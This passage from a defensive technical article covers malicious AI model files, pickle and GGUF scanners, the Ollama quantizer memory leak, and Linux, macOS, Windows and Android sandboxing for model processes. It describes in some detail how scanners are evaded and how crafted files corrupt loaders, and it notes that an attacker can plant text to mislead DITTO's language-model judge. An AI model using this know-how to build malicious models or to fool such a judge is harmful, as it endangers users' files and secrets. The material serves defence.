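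Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a format's safety depends on how much it can express. A JSON file that can name any Python function needs the same precautions as a pickle file. The ONNX format builds models from a fixed set of operations, which gives an attacker far fewer options. However, many scikit-learn models can't be converted to ONNX, and it suits inference better than further training. These limits are probably acceptable for an application that only runs models.

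The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models. On average, they rated their comfort with loading a shared Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The group was small and recruited partly through social media, but the result suggests that a reassuring name makes people less careful.

### PickleBall

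PyTorch uses one list of permitted functions for every model. PickleBall, a research tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each library. For example, a model saved by a speech library should need only the classes that library uses, which appear in its source code.

PickleBall starts with a queue containing the class that represents the model. It checks whether each class in the queue defines its own `__reduce__` method. If so, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and adds the types of that function's arguments to the queue. If not, it permits the class itself and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes. When the queue is empty, PickleBall has one list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that the file may call, which had 61 to 64 entries in the tests.

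A modified version of Python's pickle module then enforces both lists while the model loads. Python programs can add attributes to objects as they run, so the analysis can miss something that a harmless model contains. PickleBall therefore replaces a forbidden import with a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use that object.

The researchers tested this on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. A harmless model passed if it loaded and gave the same output as it did without restrictions.

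| Loader | Harmless models loaded | Malicious models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 157 of 252 (62.3%) | 84 of 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 of 252 (79.8%) | 84 of 84 |

Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall rejected, 44 came from two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO, mostly because their files use inconsistent names for the same class. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which libraries are in the test. The researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before their tool could analyse them. Enforcement increases the time spent reading the pickle data by a median of only 1.75%.

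PickleBall's perfect blocking score is limited evidence of its security. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 models labelled malicious was harmless. More importantly, nobody had designed the others to defeat PickleBall. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though they know of no such attack. Their guarantee also covers only which functions a file can reach, so it would not cover a memory error like the one in PyTorch's restricted interpreter.

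### What scanners look for and miss

A scanner examines a file and reports anything suspicious before the user loads it. For a pickle file, it usually lists the functions that the file's instructions would import and checks their names. ModelScan looks for names known to be dangerous, Fickling accepts only names known to be harmless, and PickleScan combines the two methods. Hugging Face runs PickleScan and several other scanners on uploaded files and displays the most severe result.

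No list of dangerous functions is complete. ModelScan missed nine of the 84 malicious models in the PickleBall tests. Five used functions that weren't on its list, and three loaded a further payload while running. The ninth contained an early end marker, where ModelScan stopped reading.

A scanner can also fail to find the instructions. Frameworks can unpack several kinds of archive to reach the pickle data, and a scanner that unpacks them differently may miss it. Qin and colleagues tried seven files that exploit this difference, and none of the three scanners could analyse any of them. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face, PickleScan flagged it if the name ended in `.pkl` but reported "not a pickle" if it ended in `.json`. Two of their malicious Skops files received the label "Safe" because none of the site's scanners supported that format.

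*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often scanners reach a verdict, using 135 labelled groups of pickle and PyTorch files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it reached one for only 67 groups and failed to finish scanning 48 of the malicious ones. An application that treats a missing warning as approval would have loaded those 48. Another scanner, ModelAudit, caught all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Users who see that many false alarms will probably start ignoring them.

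DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, tries to judge how a file uses a function as well as which function it names. For example, many YOLO models use a general Python function for looking up an object's attributes, but attackers can use it too, so the older scanners flag every use of it. DITTO lets the framework open the file normally, then steps in just before the pickle interpreter runs. It carries out the harmless instructions and records the risky ones without executing them. It then discards routine steps and uses a language model to judge whether the rest looks like ordinary model loading or an attack.

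The researchers tested the scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could analyse.

| Scanner | Files analysed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

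These results are much better than those of the older scanners, but they depend on the language model. DITTO normally uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The attacker also writes part of the language model's input and could include text meant to mislead it. DITTO withstood one such attempt in a preliminary test, but this is little evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker who can run the scanner privately and revise the file until it passes.

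DITTO examines only pickle data, so it offers no protection against false lengths in GGUF files. A GGUF scanner would have to make the same checks as a careful loader, and could contain the same mistakes. Any scanner also opens the untrusted file. DITTO uses the framework's own code to open it, so a memory error in that code could give the attacker control of the scanner. A cautious developer would therefore isolate the scanner too.

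### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from every byte of a file. Changing one byte gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. If a downloaded model's hash matches the one the publisher announced, the user has the same file that the publisher hashed. This check only helps if the announced hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't change, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash.

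A publisher digitally signs a file by signing its hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the signer is honest or competent, or that nobody has stolen the key.

Signing helps against some of the ways to deliver harmful code that Siddiq and colleagues list. A signature exposes a file that someone changed during download or in the local cache. It also helps against a hijacked account if the maintainer keeps the signing key somewhere else. But the stranger in the threat model can copy a popular model, add harmful code and sign the copy under a new name. Signing doesn't protect against this, because the new signature is genuine.

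A signature that covers only the weights leaves the templates, settings and Python files unprotected, so the publisher has to sign the whole repository. The application must also load the same opened file that it checked, or an attacker could swap the file between the check and the load.

An organisation that reviews its models can still record the hash of each approved file and refuse all others, which stops later substitutions. But if the reviewers missed a false tensor size and approved a malicious file, that file will pass the hash check every time someone loads it.

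### What a takeover still yields

These measures make it less likely that a malicious file will take over the process that loads it, but they do not limit what an attacker can do after a takeover. According to OSV, the second PyTorch flaw could allow code execution "in the context of the victim's process". In the note-taking application, that process has access to every note, the synchronization token and a network connection. To reduce the damage, the developer has to remove that access before the process opens the file.

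## Dividing the application into processes with different rights

Developers of network services faced this problem long before local AI existed. The remote-login program OpenSSH reads complicated messages from anyone who connects, and it originally ran with the rights of the superuser, the Unix account that can do anything on the machine. It couldn't drop those rights after starting because it needed them throughout a connection, for example to sign messages with the machine's private key. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they divided OpenSSH so that the code reading those messages no longer had superuser rights.

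### OpenSSH's monitor and child

For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process to handle all the network traffic. Before the child accepts any data, it switches to an otherwise unused account and makes an empty directory the root of its file system. It can still communicate with the monitor through a socket, a two-way channel.

To do something that requires special rights, the child sends the monitor a request with a type number. The monitor has a table of the types it accepts at each stage of a login. At the start it accepts only two, one for choosing the numbers for a key exchange and one for signing the result, and the child may use each once. If the child sends an invalid request, the monitor shuts down.

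The monitor never gives the child the private key. The child sends a hash and gets back a signature. When a logged-in user needs a terminal, the monitor opens the device and passes the child a file descriptor for it.

Provos and colleagues examined five known flaws in OpenSSH and judged that the split would have contained all of them. Three had let an attacker without an account become superuser: an integer overflow in packet handling, a memory error in the compression library zlib, and a bug in challenge-response login. After the split, that attacker would control only the unprivileged child. The other two, in the channel code and in Kerberos ticket passing, required the attacker to log in first and would have given them only that account's rights. The researchers based this judgment on where the faulty code would run and don't report trying the attacks. But some of the flaws were unknown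 when they built the design, so they hadn't chosen it to fit these cases.

The zlib flaw is the closest match to local AI because it was in a library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. Likewise, the developer of a note-taking application that uses llama.cpp could not find a flaw in llama.cpp by auditing the application's own code.

After the split, 67.7% of OpenSSH's code, including outside libraries, ran without special rights. The split required changing about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the measurement error. The researchers attribute this to the two processes never exchanging large amounts of data. An application that sent gigabytes of weights through a socket would slow down more, but it can pass a file descriptor instead. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation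 mandatory.

After login, OpenSSH starts a new child with all the rights of the user, who is entitled to them. This step doesn't carry over to local AI, where the design has to protect the user's files, so the model process has to stay as restricted as OpenSSH's pre-login child the whole time it runs. A desktop application also usually lacks the superuser rights that the monitor needs to switch accounts, so it has to use other operating-system restrictions.

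### Components and their rights

A local AI application needs more than two parts. The table shows one reasonable way to divide it. The model store is the folder where the application keeps its models, and the writer is the component that saves documents.

| Component | Network | Model store | User's files | Credentials | Graphics device | Starting programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloader | Model registry only | Writes one temporary file | No | Registry token, if needed | No | No |
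| Importer and converter | No | Reads one model, writes one new file | No | No | No | No |
| Model process | No | Reads one model | No | No | For computation | No |
| Broker | No | Reads and adds models | No | No | No | The other components only |
| Writer | No | No | Writes after checking | No | No | Approved commands, in an agent |
| User interface | No | No | Reads what the user opens | No | For drawing | No |

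Only the converter and the model process interpret a model file, and neither can change the user's documents or contact anyone. If a pickle file runs an attacker's code in the converter, that code can read one model and write one file. A Python converter also needs to read its own libraries, but not to change them. The note-taking application's synchronization code would be a seventh component. It would have access to the notes, the token and a network connection, but would never open a model.

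The downloader doesn't interpret weights, but it does read replies from an untrusted registry. If it can write only to one file that is already open, a crafted identifier can't change where it writes, which rules out the file-path flaws that Sen and colleagues counted in Ollama. The broker then calculates the file's hash and uses it as the permanent name. Ollama's store also names its files by their SHA-256 hashes, according to *ollama architecture* (2026). The name is safe only if the application calculates the hash itself instead of copying it from the registry's reply.

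The broker handles model files only as bytes to hash. Letting it read even a little metadata, perhaps to show the model's name in a menu, would put a GGUF parser in the component that starts all the others.

### Loading a model step by step

Suppose the user of the divided note-taking application asks for a summary. The load could go like this:

1. The user interface sends the broker the model's identifier. The broker looks it up in its own list, so the request never contains a file path.
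2. The broker opens the model file for reading only and compares its hash with the one recorded when the user added the model.
3. The broker starts the model process with one end of a socket, no other open files and no inherited environment variables.
4. The operating system's restrictions take effect in the new process before it receives any part of the file.
5. The broker sends the file descriptor through the socket. The model process maps the file, parses the header, reserves memory and builds the model.
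6. The model process reports that it is ready. The user interface can now send the text of the note and receive a summary.

In step 3, the broker should start a fresh program. Unix also lets a process create a child by copying itself, but the copy starts with everything in the parent's memory, including any secrets, and with the same memory layout. An attacker who learns an address in one child can therefore use it against the next.

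The message in step 6 can be very simple. llama.cpp's server has a router mode that starts a child process for each model. In Debian's copy of *server-models.cpp*, the child reports with a fixed piece of text. An attacker who controls the child can send that text too, so the broker mustn't grant any new rights when it receives the text.

The message may also never arrive. llama.cpp's *fix router mode deadlock on child crash and TOCTOU race in models_max* describes a bug where the operating system killed a child process before it had reported, so the router kept listing the model as loading. A broker therefore has to watch for the child's exit and set a time limit. If it does both, a damaged model causes only a minor problem. In *Error running Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B quantized model with Ollama*, a forum post about an old Ollama version, a tensor with the wrong shape stopped the process running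 the model, and the user got an error message.

The broker shouldn't keep restarting a model that crashes. Some attacks work only if the attacker guesses a memory address correctly, and every automatic restart gives them another guess. After two or three failures, the broker should stop and ask the user.

### Verifying and loading the same bytes

The hash check in step 2 is useful only if the model process loads exactly the bytes that the broker hashed. The broker should therefore pass the model process the descriptor it used for hashing, not a file path, because a descriptor stays attached to the same file even if someone renames that file or puts another in its place.

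A descriptor doesn't stop a program with write permission from changing the file in place, though. If the model process has mapped the file, the new bytes can appear in its memory during loading, which can defeat even a careful parser. Suppose the loader reads a length of 40, checks it, reserves 40 bytes, and then reads the length from the mapped file again before copying. If the length has changed to 4,000 by then, the loader writes far past the end of those 40 bytes.

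The broker therefore has to make the file unchangeable first and hash it afterwards. There are several ways to do this:

- **A separate account.** The model store belongs to an account that only the broker uses. The broker copies each new file into the store itself, because a downloader that still has the original open for writing could go on changing it.
- **fs-verity.** This Linux feature makes a file permanently read-only and stores hashes of its blocks. The kernel checks each block against them when it reads it from disk. Linux refuses to turn the feature on while any program has the file open for writing.
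- **A sealed memory file.** On Linux, the broker can copy the model into a file that exists only in memory and then seal it against changes. For a large model this takes several gigabytes and a slower start.
- **Windows sharing modes.** A program can open a file so that nobody else can open it for writing until it closes its handle.

A separate account makes the most sense for a daemon. In an ordinary desktop application, the user owns the model store, and any program the user runs can change it. But that program can already read the user's documents, so it gains little by tampering with a model.

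Hashing a 3.5 GB model at 1 GB per second adds 3.5 seconds to every load. With fs-verity, the broker can hash the whole file once, when the user adds it, and then compare only a short value that the kernel keeps for the file. If a model has several files, the broker needs a list of all their hashes and has to pass a descriptor for each file.

A matching hash shouldn't earn a model any extra rights, because the file may have been malicious from the start.

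### Conversion, quantization and previews

A developer who isolates inference may still leave the model parser in the main process for other jobs, such as converting a model or previewing its size or template before the user runs it. These jobs need the same isolation as loading. Conversion exposes a program to the same flaws as loading, and a preview skips the weights but still parses the metadata, where many of the known flaws are.

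Ollama, for example, already runs inference in a separate process, called the runner. Its code documentation on pkg.go.dev (2025) lists a function that starts the runner as a separate command. But Ollama's server also parses model files itself. The blog post *Ollama models not loading after update (dual RTX 3060)* (2025) notes that the server opens the GGUF header when it handles a request to show a model's details.

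Parsing model files inside the server process has repeatedly let a malformed file stop the whole server. In Ollama versions up to 0.3.14, creating a model from a crafted file caused a division by zero, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-0317* (2025). VulnCheck's *Ollama remote denial of service via attacker-controlled allocation in GGUF metadata parser* describes a newer flaw in which a file smaller than one kilobyte can stop the server. False lengths and counts in the file cause an error that the server's usual recovery code doesn't catch. If a separate process had parsed these files, only that process would have stopped.

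A converted model is a new file with a new hash, so the publisher's signature no longer covers it. An attacker who has taken over the converter can also write anything into the output. The broker should wait until the converter has exited, make the new file unchangeable, record its hash and treat it as no safer than the original.

### The Ollama memory leak

In February 2026, Cyera reported a flaw in Ollama that leaked other users' conversations through the quantizer. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the quantizer used the tensor dimensions given in the file without checking whether the file had that much data. Go's bounds checks didn't catch this because the code used the `unsafe` package, which bypasses them. If the dimensions were too large, the quantizer read past the data into neighbouring memory and wrote the contents into the new model as weights.

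Ollama can also upload models to a registry. Someone who could send requests to the server could make it create such a model and upload it to a machine they controlled. Cyera tested this while three other people were using the server. The uploaded file contained those users' prompts, along with system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) and the server's environment variables.

The file names in GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) show that the quantizer ran inside the server, so everything in the server's memory was exposed. A quantizer running in its own process would have had very little to leak.

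| Secret | Why the server had it | In a separate converter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and conversations | Users send them through the server | Absent |
| System prompts of other models | The server handles requests for every model | Absent |
| Output of coding tools connected to Ollama | The tools include it in their requests | Absent |
| Keys in environment variables | The server inherited them when it started | Absent if the broker clears the environment |

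The converter should also exit after each job. If it stays running, its memory may still contain parts of the previous user's private model.

A sandbox around the whole of Ollama would probably not have prevented the leak. The server read a model, wrote a model and contacted a registry, all of which it needs permission to do. The secrets would have been safe only if the process reading the file didn't have them in its memory.

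The bug would still exist in a separate converter. The new model would contain leftover bytes from the converter's memory, and an attacker could still make the server upload other models, because the create and upload requests needed no password. An attacker who can only publish a model file, as in the note-taking example, would have a harder time, because they would have to wait for a user to quantize the file and then share the result.

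The number of servers at risk is less clear. Cyera counts about 300,000 on the public internet and writes that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default. According to GCVE's record, Ollama accepts them only from the same computer by default, but many installations change this setting. The record rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10 and listed no known attacks in early May 2026.

Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1 by comparing each tensor's position and size with the length of the file and adding a check to the quantizer. The CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes the same causes under a different number, CVE-2026-5757. On 22 April it stated that no patch was available. The two records probably describe the same flaw, in which case the fix was almost two months old by then.

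### One process per model, client or session

A model process can read everything that passes through it, so the developer has to decide what may share a process. At a minimum, each model needs its own. Otherwise, a malicious model that the user tries once could read their conversations with a model they use every day. llama.cpp's router and Ollama both run each model in a separate process, although their documentation presents this as protection against crashes. *New in llama.cpp* (2025) says that if one model crashes, the others keep running. Without a sandbox, however, a separate process doesn't confine an attacker.

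One process per model isn't enough if the clients, meaning the people or programs that send requests, don't trust each other. If two clients share a process, one might read the other's prompts through a request-handling flaw like those Cyera found in llama.cpp's server. A daemon that serves several accounts should therefore have a separate model process for each account. On a computer with one user, clients such as a notes program and a browser extension probably shouldn't share a process either.

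More processes need more memory, though not always in proportion. Several processes that map the same file for reading can share one copy of the weights in main memory. A GPU usually needs a separate copy for each process, so four clients, each with its own process, use 14 GB of graphics memory for a 3.5 GB model. If that doesn't fit, the broker can let clients take turns and start a new process for each, but each new process has to load the model again. Firefox divides the work more coarsely, using two inference processes.

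Starting a new process for each session protects one conversation from the next. The wait for a new process to start is worthwhile after confidential work or when requests come from strangers, but probably not when one person asks the same trusted model about recipes all evening.

Restarting the process removes any attacker's code running in it and discards the prompts and the key-value cache, where the engine keeps its intermediate results for a conversation. Ollama does this as a side effect of saving memory. According to *ollama server scheduling*, it ends a runner after five minutes without requests by default. A busy server may never be idle that long, so a restart meant as protection needs its own schedule.

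The broker also has to be able to end the process by force. To stop the runner, Ollama sends a signal that a program can ignore, and an attacker in control of the runner would ignore it. If the process is still running after a short wait, the broker should send the operating system's other signal, which no program can ignore.

If a crafted request compromised the process, restarting it with the same harmless model gives the user a clean process, but files on disk remain unchanged. A malicious model file will take over the new process as soon as it loads, and a malicious saved session can do the same. After a suspicious crash, the broker should therefore start the new process without the old session and let the user decide whether to load that model again.

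## Restricting the model process with operating-system controls

Once the broker has started the model process, the safety of the user's notes depends on what the operating system lets that process do. By default, it has all the rights of the user's account, just as the undivided application did. Unless the system restricts this, it can also request access to the memory of other programs under the same account, as a debugger does. An attacker who controlled the model process could then take over the broker without sending it any messages.

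Linux has several controls that remove these powers. They check different things, so a developer has to combine them.

### Separate accounts and namespaces

OpenSSH ran its exposed child process under an otherwise unused account, and a daemon can do the same with a model process. When the model process opens a file, the kernel checks the process's account against the file's owner and permissions. The kernel also refuses its requests to trace or stop another account's processes. But file permissions don't block network access, and the process can still read files that are open to every account. Two model processes under the same spare account can also interfere with each other. Setting up accounts requires administrator rights, so most desktop applications need another method.

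A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that the kernel normally shares. In a mount namespace, the model process has its own directory tree, which might contain only the libraries it needs, so trying to open the user's notes by path fails. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside. A process-ID namespace hides programs outside it, so the model process can't trace them by ID. The kernel applies these restrictions when the process looks something up, so files it opened earlier stay usable.

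Creating most namespaces requires a capability, one of the pieces into which Linux divides the superuser's powers. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes how ordinary programs get around this by first creating a user namespace, which needs no capability and gives them every capability inside it. These capabilities apply only within the namespace, but they let a program reach kernel code that normally only the superuser can reach, and some of that code has had serious flaws. Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces for this reason. The broker should create the namespaces it needs and then prevent the model process from creating more.

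Programs on the same machine often communicate through Unix sockets, many of which have an address in the file system. The manual page *systemd.exec(5)* notes that a process in a private network namespace can still reach these sockets. Password stores and programs that hold keys for remote login commonly listen on them, so the mount namespace has to hide these sockets from the model process.

### System call filters

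Seccomp lets a program give the kernel a small filter to run at every later system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's number, its arguments and the processor architecture. It can allow the call, make it fail with an error, or end the process. It must check the architecture because the same number can mean different calls in different processor modes.

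A seccomp filter can't tell which file a program is trying to open, because the system call's argument holds only the path's memory address and seccomp doesn't let filters read the memory there. Even if it did, another thread could change the path after the filter had approved it and before the kernel used it. The filter can therefore block opening files altogether, but it can't allow one folder and block the rest.

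Filtering system calls works better when the filter can check a value in the argument itself, rather than in memory that the argument points to. For example, a filter can let a program reserve memory but refuse memory that the program could both write to and run as code. The older Linux call for creating threads and processes, `clone`, has its options in an argument, so a filter can allow threads and refuse new processes. The newer call, `clone3`, keeps its options in memory, where the filter can't read them. Developers therefore usually make `clone3` fail as if the kernel didn't support it, and the standard C library then falls back to `clone`.

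The filter should list the allowed calls and refuse all others, because new kernels keep adding calls. One of these, io_uring, lets a program queue file and network operations that seccomp never checks individually. A filter written before io_uring existed blocks it only if it refuses every unlisted call. To find out which calls a program needs, the developer can set the filter to log calls instead of refusing them, then load a range of ordinary models. This test needs to run on more than one machine, because some calls, such as reading the clock, may reach the kernel on one computer but not on another.

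According to the manual page *seccomp(2)*, child processes inherit a seccomp filter, and it stays in force when a process starts a different program. The Linux kernel documentation warns against letting a filtered process trace others, even ones in the same sandbox, because a tracer can change a system call after the filter has run.

The same documentation states that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox", meaning that a filter cannot identify documents or secrets and mainly reduces how much of the kernel a program can reach. This reduction still matters a great deal because an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can switch off every other control in this list.

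### Landlock

Landlock can apply different rules to different file paths, and a program can use it without administrator's rights. The program first lists the kinds of action to restrict, such as reading, writing or executing files. It then adds exceptions, such as permission to read anything under `/usr`, and applies the rules to itself. It can't remove the rules afterwards, but it can add more layers of restrictions, up to 16 in total, including the first layer and any inherited from a parent process.

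The kernel checks the rules when the program opens a file, not at each later read or write. Salaün states that files opened before the restrictions began are exempt. This suits the divided application, where the broker opens the model and passes its file descriptor to a process that can't open any files.

How much Landlock can restrict depends on the kernel, and programs have to ask which version they are running on.

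| Landlock version | What it can newly restrict |
|---|---|
| 1 | Opening, creating, deleting and executing files |
| 3 | Cutting files short |
| 4 | TCP connections, by port |
| 5 | Commands to devices |
| 6 | Signals, and Unix sockets without a file-system address |
| 9 | Unix sockets with a file-system address |
| 10 | UDP traffic, by port |
| 12 | Capabilities and namespaces |

Debian's *landlock.rst*, which comes with Linux 6.19, describes network rules only for TCP. On such a kernel, a process restricted only by Landlock could still send the user's notes out over UDP. The rules for capabilities and namespaces are too new to appear in Salaün's June 2026 edition.

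Even the newest version of Landlock has gaps. Its network rules can restrict ports but not addresses, so a process allowed to connect to port 443 can contact any web server. The TCP rules don't cover related protocols such as Multipath TCP. Landlock also can't yet stop a process from changing a file's permissions or checking whether a file exists. A seccomp filter can close most of these gaps by blocking the relevant system calls altogether.

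Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever rules the kernel supports and carry on without the rest. In his sample code, a program on a kernel without Landlock prints a message and continues unprotected. This is sensible for a program that rarely opens a dangerous file. An application that mainly opens large files from strangers should probably set a minimum level of isolation instead, such as no file or network access, and refuse to load a model if it can't enforce that minimum. However, a user who gets only an error may switch to a program with no sandbox at all. Namespaces and seccomp are older than Landlock and can often provide the minimum without it.

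### Resource limits and systemd services

Unlike these controls, resource limits stop a model file from exhausting the computer's memory, which is what the false metadata count did in LocalAI. The kernel checks the limits whenever a process requests more memory.

The traditional limits on address space and number of processes are often unsuitable for a model process. *systemd.exec(5)* advises against the address-space limit because it counts the addresses a program has reserved, not the memory it uses. A mapped 14 GB model takes up 14 GB of addresses even if little of it is in memory. The process limit counts every process the user is running. Limits on a control group, a set of processes that Linux measures together, avoid both problems. The broker can also mark the model process as the first to end if memory runs out, so that the user's unsaved note survives. It should also turn off core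 dumps, because these copies of a crashed program's memory can leave prompts on the disk.

On most Linux distributions, a program called systemd starts and supervises daemons, and an administrator can ask it to sandbox them with a few lines in a settings file:

- `ProtectSystem=strict` makes nearly the whole file system read-only.
- `ProtectHome=yes` hides home folders and the folder where each user's session keeps its sockets.
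- `PrivateNetwork=yes` puts the service in an empty network namespace.
- `PrivateDevices=yes` hides physical devices, including any graphics processor.

systemd applies these before the program's first instruction, so the program can't forget to. But they apply to the whole service. Ollama's service downloads models as well as running them, so it can't do without a network. ArchWiki, the documentation of the Arch Linux distribution, rates `PrivateNetwork` as highly effective but very likely to break something. Only a service that contains nothing but the model process can easily use it.

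The manual page lists further weaknesses. Making a folder read-only doesn't stop a process from connecting to a Unix socket inside it. A drive plugged in after the service has started can be writable by the service, even if it appears below a read-only folder. If the kernel lacks a feature, systemd silently skips many of the options that need it. An administrator should therefore test the running service rather than rely on the settings file.

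### A CPU-only model process on Linux

Suppose the note-taking application runs a 3.5 GB model on the processor alone. The model process needs four things from the kernel:

- memory for the working data, up to a limit of perhaps 6 GB;
- threads, and a way for them to wait for each other;
- the model file, which it maps from a descriptor opened for reading only;
- one socket to the broker, over which it receives the descriptor and the note and sends back the summary.

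The model process doesn't need to open files by path, because the broker has already opened the only file it needs. The broker and the model process can then deny everything else. They can use two controls for most denials, in case a kernel lacks one or the developer makes a mistake in the other.

| Denied action | Main control | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Opening any path | Landlock with no exceptions | seccomp refuses the calls that open files |
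| Contacting the network | Empty network namespace | seccomp refuses to create sockets |
| Starting programs | seccomp refuses the calls that do so | Landlock refuses to execute files |
| Tracing other processes | seccomp refuses the tracing calls | Landlock allows tracing only inside the same sandbox |
| Stopping other processes | Landlock's signal rule | Process-ID namespace |
| Changing the model file | Read-only descriptor | Landlock and seccomp, as for opening paths |
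| Creating namespaces | seccomp refuses the calls | Landlock version 12 |

The model file needs more than one control because a read-only descriptor alone may not prevent writes. Linux lists a process's open files under `/proc`, and the process can reopen one there for writing if the file's permissions allow it. They usually do in a desktop application, because the user owns the file. However, reopening the file requires a path, and the model process can't open files by path.

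If an attacker uses a malicious model to take over the process, they can read the model and the note, use up to 6 GB of memory and keep the processor busy. They can also send the broker any message, or look for a kernel flaw in the few system calls the process is still allowed to make.

### Restricting before parsing

These restrictions would also stop the program from starting normally. It has to open its libraries, find out how many processor cores there are and perhaps choose a version of its code to match. The developer therefore has to separate this preparation from reading the model:

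1. The broker creates the namespaces and the memory limit, then starts the program with one socket and an empty environment.
2. The program loads every library it will need and reads its settings. All of this comes from the application's developer, not from the model's publisher.
3. It closes any files it opened along the way.
4. It gives up the ability to gain rights by starting other programs. Some program files, such as the one for running commands as the superuser, always run with their owner's rights. Linux requires this step before an ordinary program may use Landlock or seccomp.
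5. It applies Landlock and then seccomp. In the opposite order, the filter would refuse the Landlock calls.
6. It tries to open a file and a network connection, and exits if either attempt succeeds.
7. It tells the broker that it is ready, and the broker sends the model's descriptor.

The broker can trust the message in step 7 because nothing from the attacker has reached the process yet, but it can't trust anything the process sends later in the same way. For a model that runs on a graphics processor, the program would also open the device before step 4.

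Libraries can still cause problems after this. Some load another library the first time a certain function runs, which may be hours later, and the attempt then fails. Others start worker threads as soon as they load. By default, Landlock and seccomp restrict only the calling thread and any threads or processes it starts afterwards. A worker thread from step 2 would keep all its rights, and because threads share memory, an attacker could use it to do what the restricted threads can't. The program should either apply the restrictions before any library starts a thread or use the options that restrict all threads at once. Landlock has had such an option since version 8.

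The process needs to restrict itself before it loads the model. Waiting until afterwards is convenient, because everything that might need a file has then finished, but it gives no protection against the malicious GGUF file from the note-taking example. The false length takes effect while the loader is reading the metadata, so the attacker's code runs with the user's full rights and never calls the lockdown function.

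Even if the lockdown still happens, perhaps because the attacker wants the application to look normal, the attacker can open the user's documents and a network connection beforehand, and both stay usable. They can also start another program, which the later restrictions won't cover. Locking down late still helps against a crafted request to a harmless model, like those Tokarev and Itach studied, but it offers no protection against a malicious model file.

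### macOS, Windows and Android

On macOS, a developer lists an application's rights, such as network access, as entitlements in its code signature. The App Sandbox enforces these from when the process starts. The application has a private folder and gains access to other files when the user picks them in the system's file dialog. If a sandboxed application starts a child process directly, the child inherits the same sandbox, so it can't have fewer rights than its parent.

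On macOS, an application can load models in an XPC service, a small program inside the application's package that macOS starts on request and that has its own entitlements. A note-taking application, for example, can keep its network access while the service that loads models has none, and it can send the service an open file. The developer must also turn on the sandbox for the service. Entitlements are too broad to block particular system calls. The service can also still write to its own private folder, so a hijacked service could leave files there for its next run.

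Windows gives every process a token that lists its account, groups and privileges. When the process tries to open an object, Windows compares the token with the object's permissions. Chromium's *Sandbox* explains how the browser creates a restricted token by removing almost everything from the user's token. With the strictest version, Windows lets the process open almost no existing files or other objects. As on Linux, a broker opens what the process needs and passes it in.

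The restricted token leaves a few gaps, and Chromium closes most of them with other controls. An AppContainer blocks network access unless the developer grants it. A job object, which sets common limits for a group of processes, stops the process from starting others or reading the clipboard. It can also limit memory, though Chromium doesn't use it for that. Programs whose windows share a desktop can send each other messages without a security check, so Chromium puts sandboxed processes on a separate, invisible desktop. Drives in the old FAT format remain unprotected because they store no permissions. An attacker who can guess the names of files on such a drive can read and change those files despite the token.

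Windows programs also need more access while starting up than they do afterward. Chromium therefore starts the process with two tokens, a strict one for the process and a looser one that only the first thread can use. When the libraries have loaded, that thread permanently gives up the looser token. It has to close sensitive files and other objects first, because an attacker could use any left open to escape the sandbox. Windows can block a process's windowing and graphics calls as a group, but it has no equivalent of a seccomp filter for blocking individual calls. Antivirus programs can also weaken the sandbox by inserting their own code into the process.

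Android runs each application under its own account, so Tokarev and Itach's takeover reached one application's files and not the whole phone. A developer can also declare part of the application as an isolated process. Android then runs that part under a temporary account with no permissions, so it can't open the application's private files or use the network. The rest of the application opens the model file and passes the open file to the isolated process. If llama.cpp had run this way, the attackers could not have read the stored credentials or sent them anywhere. The developer can't adjust these restrictions much, but a model process running on the CPU needs almost nothing that they forbid.

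### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

All the controls so far depend on the kernel, and the model process can attack the kernel through any system call it is still allowed to make. A container engine such as Docker packages a program with its files and runs it using namespaces, resource limits and a seccomp filter, but the program still shares the kernel with everything else on the computer. A container is therefore about as strong as the same controls applied by hand. In practice it is usually weaker, because the default settings have to suit a web server or a database as well as a model process.

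gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program, written in Go, that intercepts the container's system calls and carries them out itself, using a much smaller set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker would first have to break out of gVisor and then find a flaw within that smaller set. Programs that make many system calls run noticeably slower, but inference spends most of its time on arithmetic, so it should suffer less than most.

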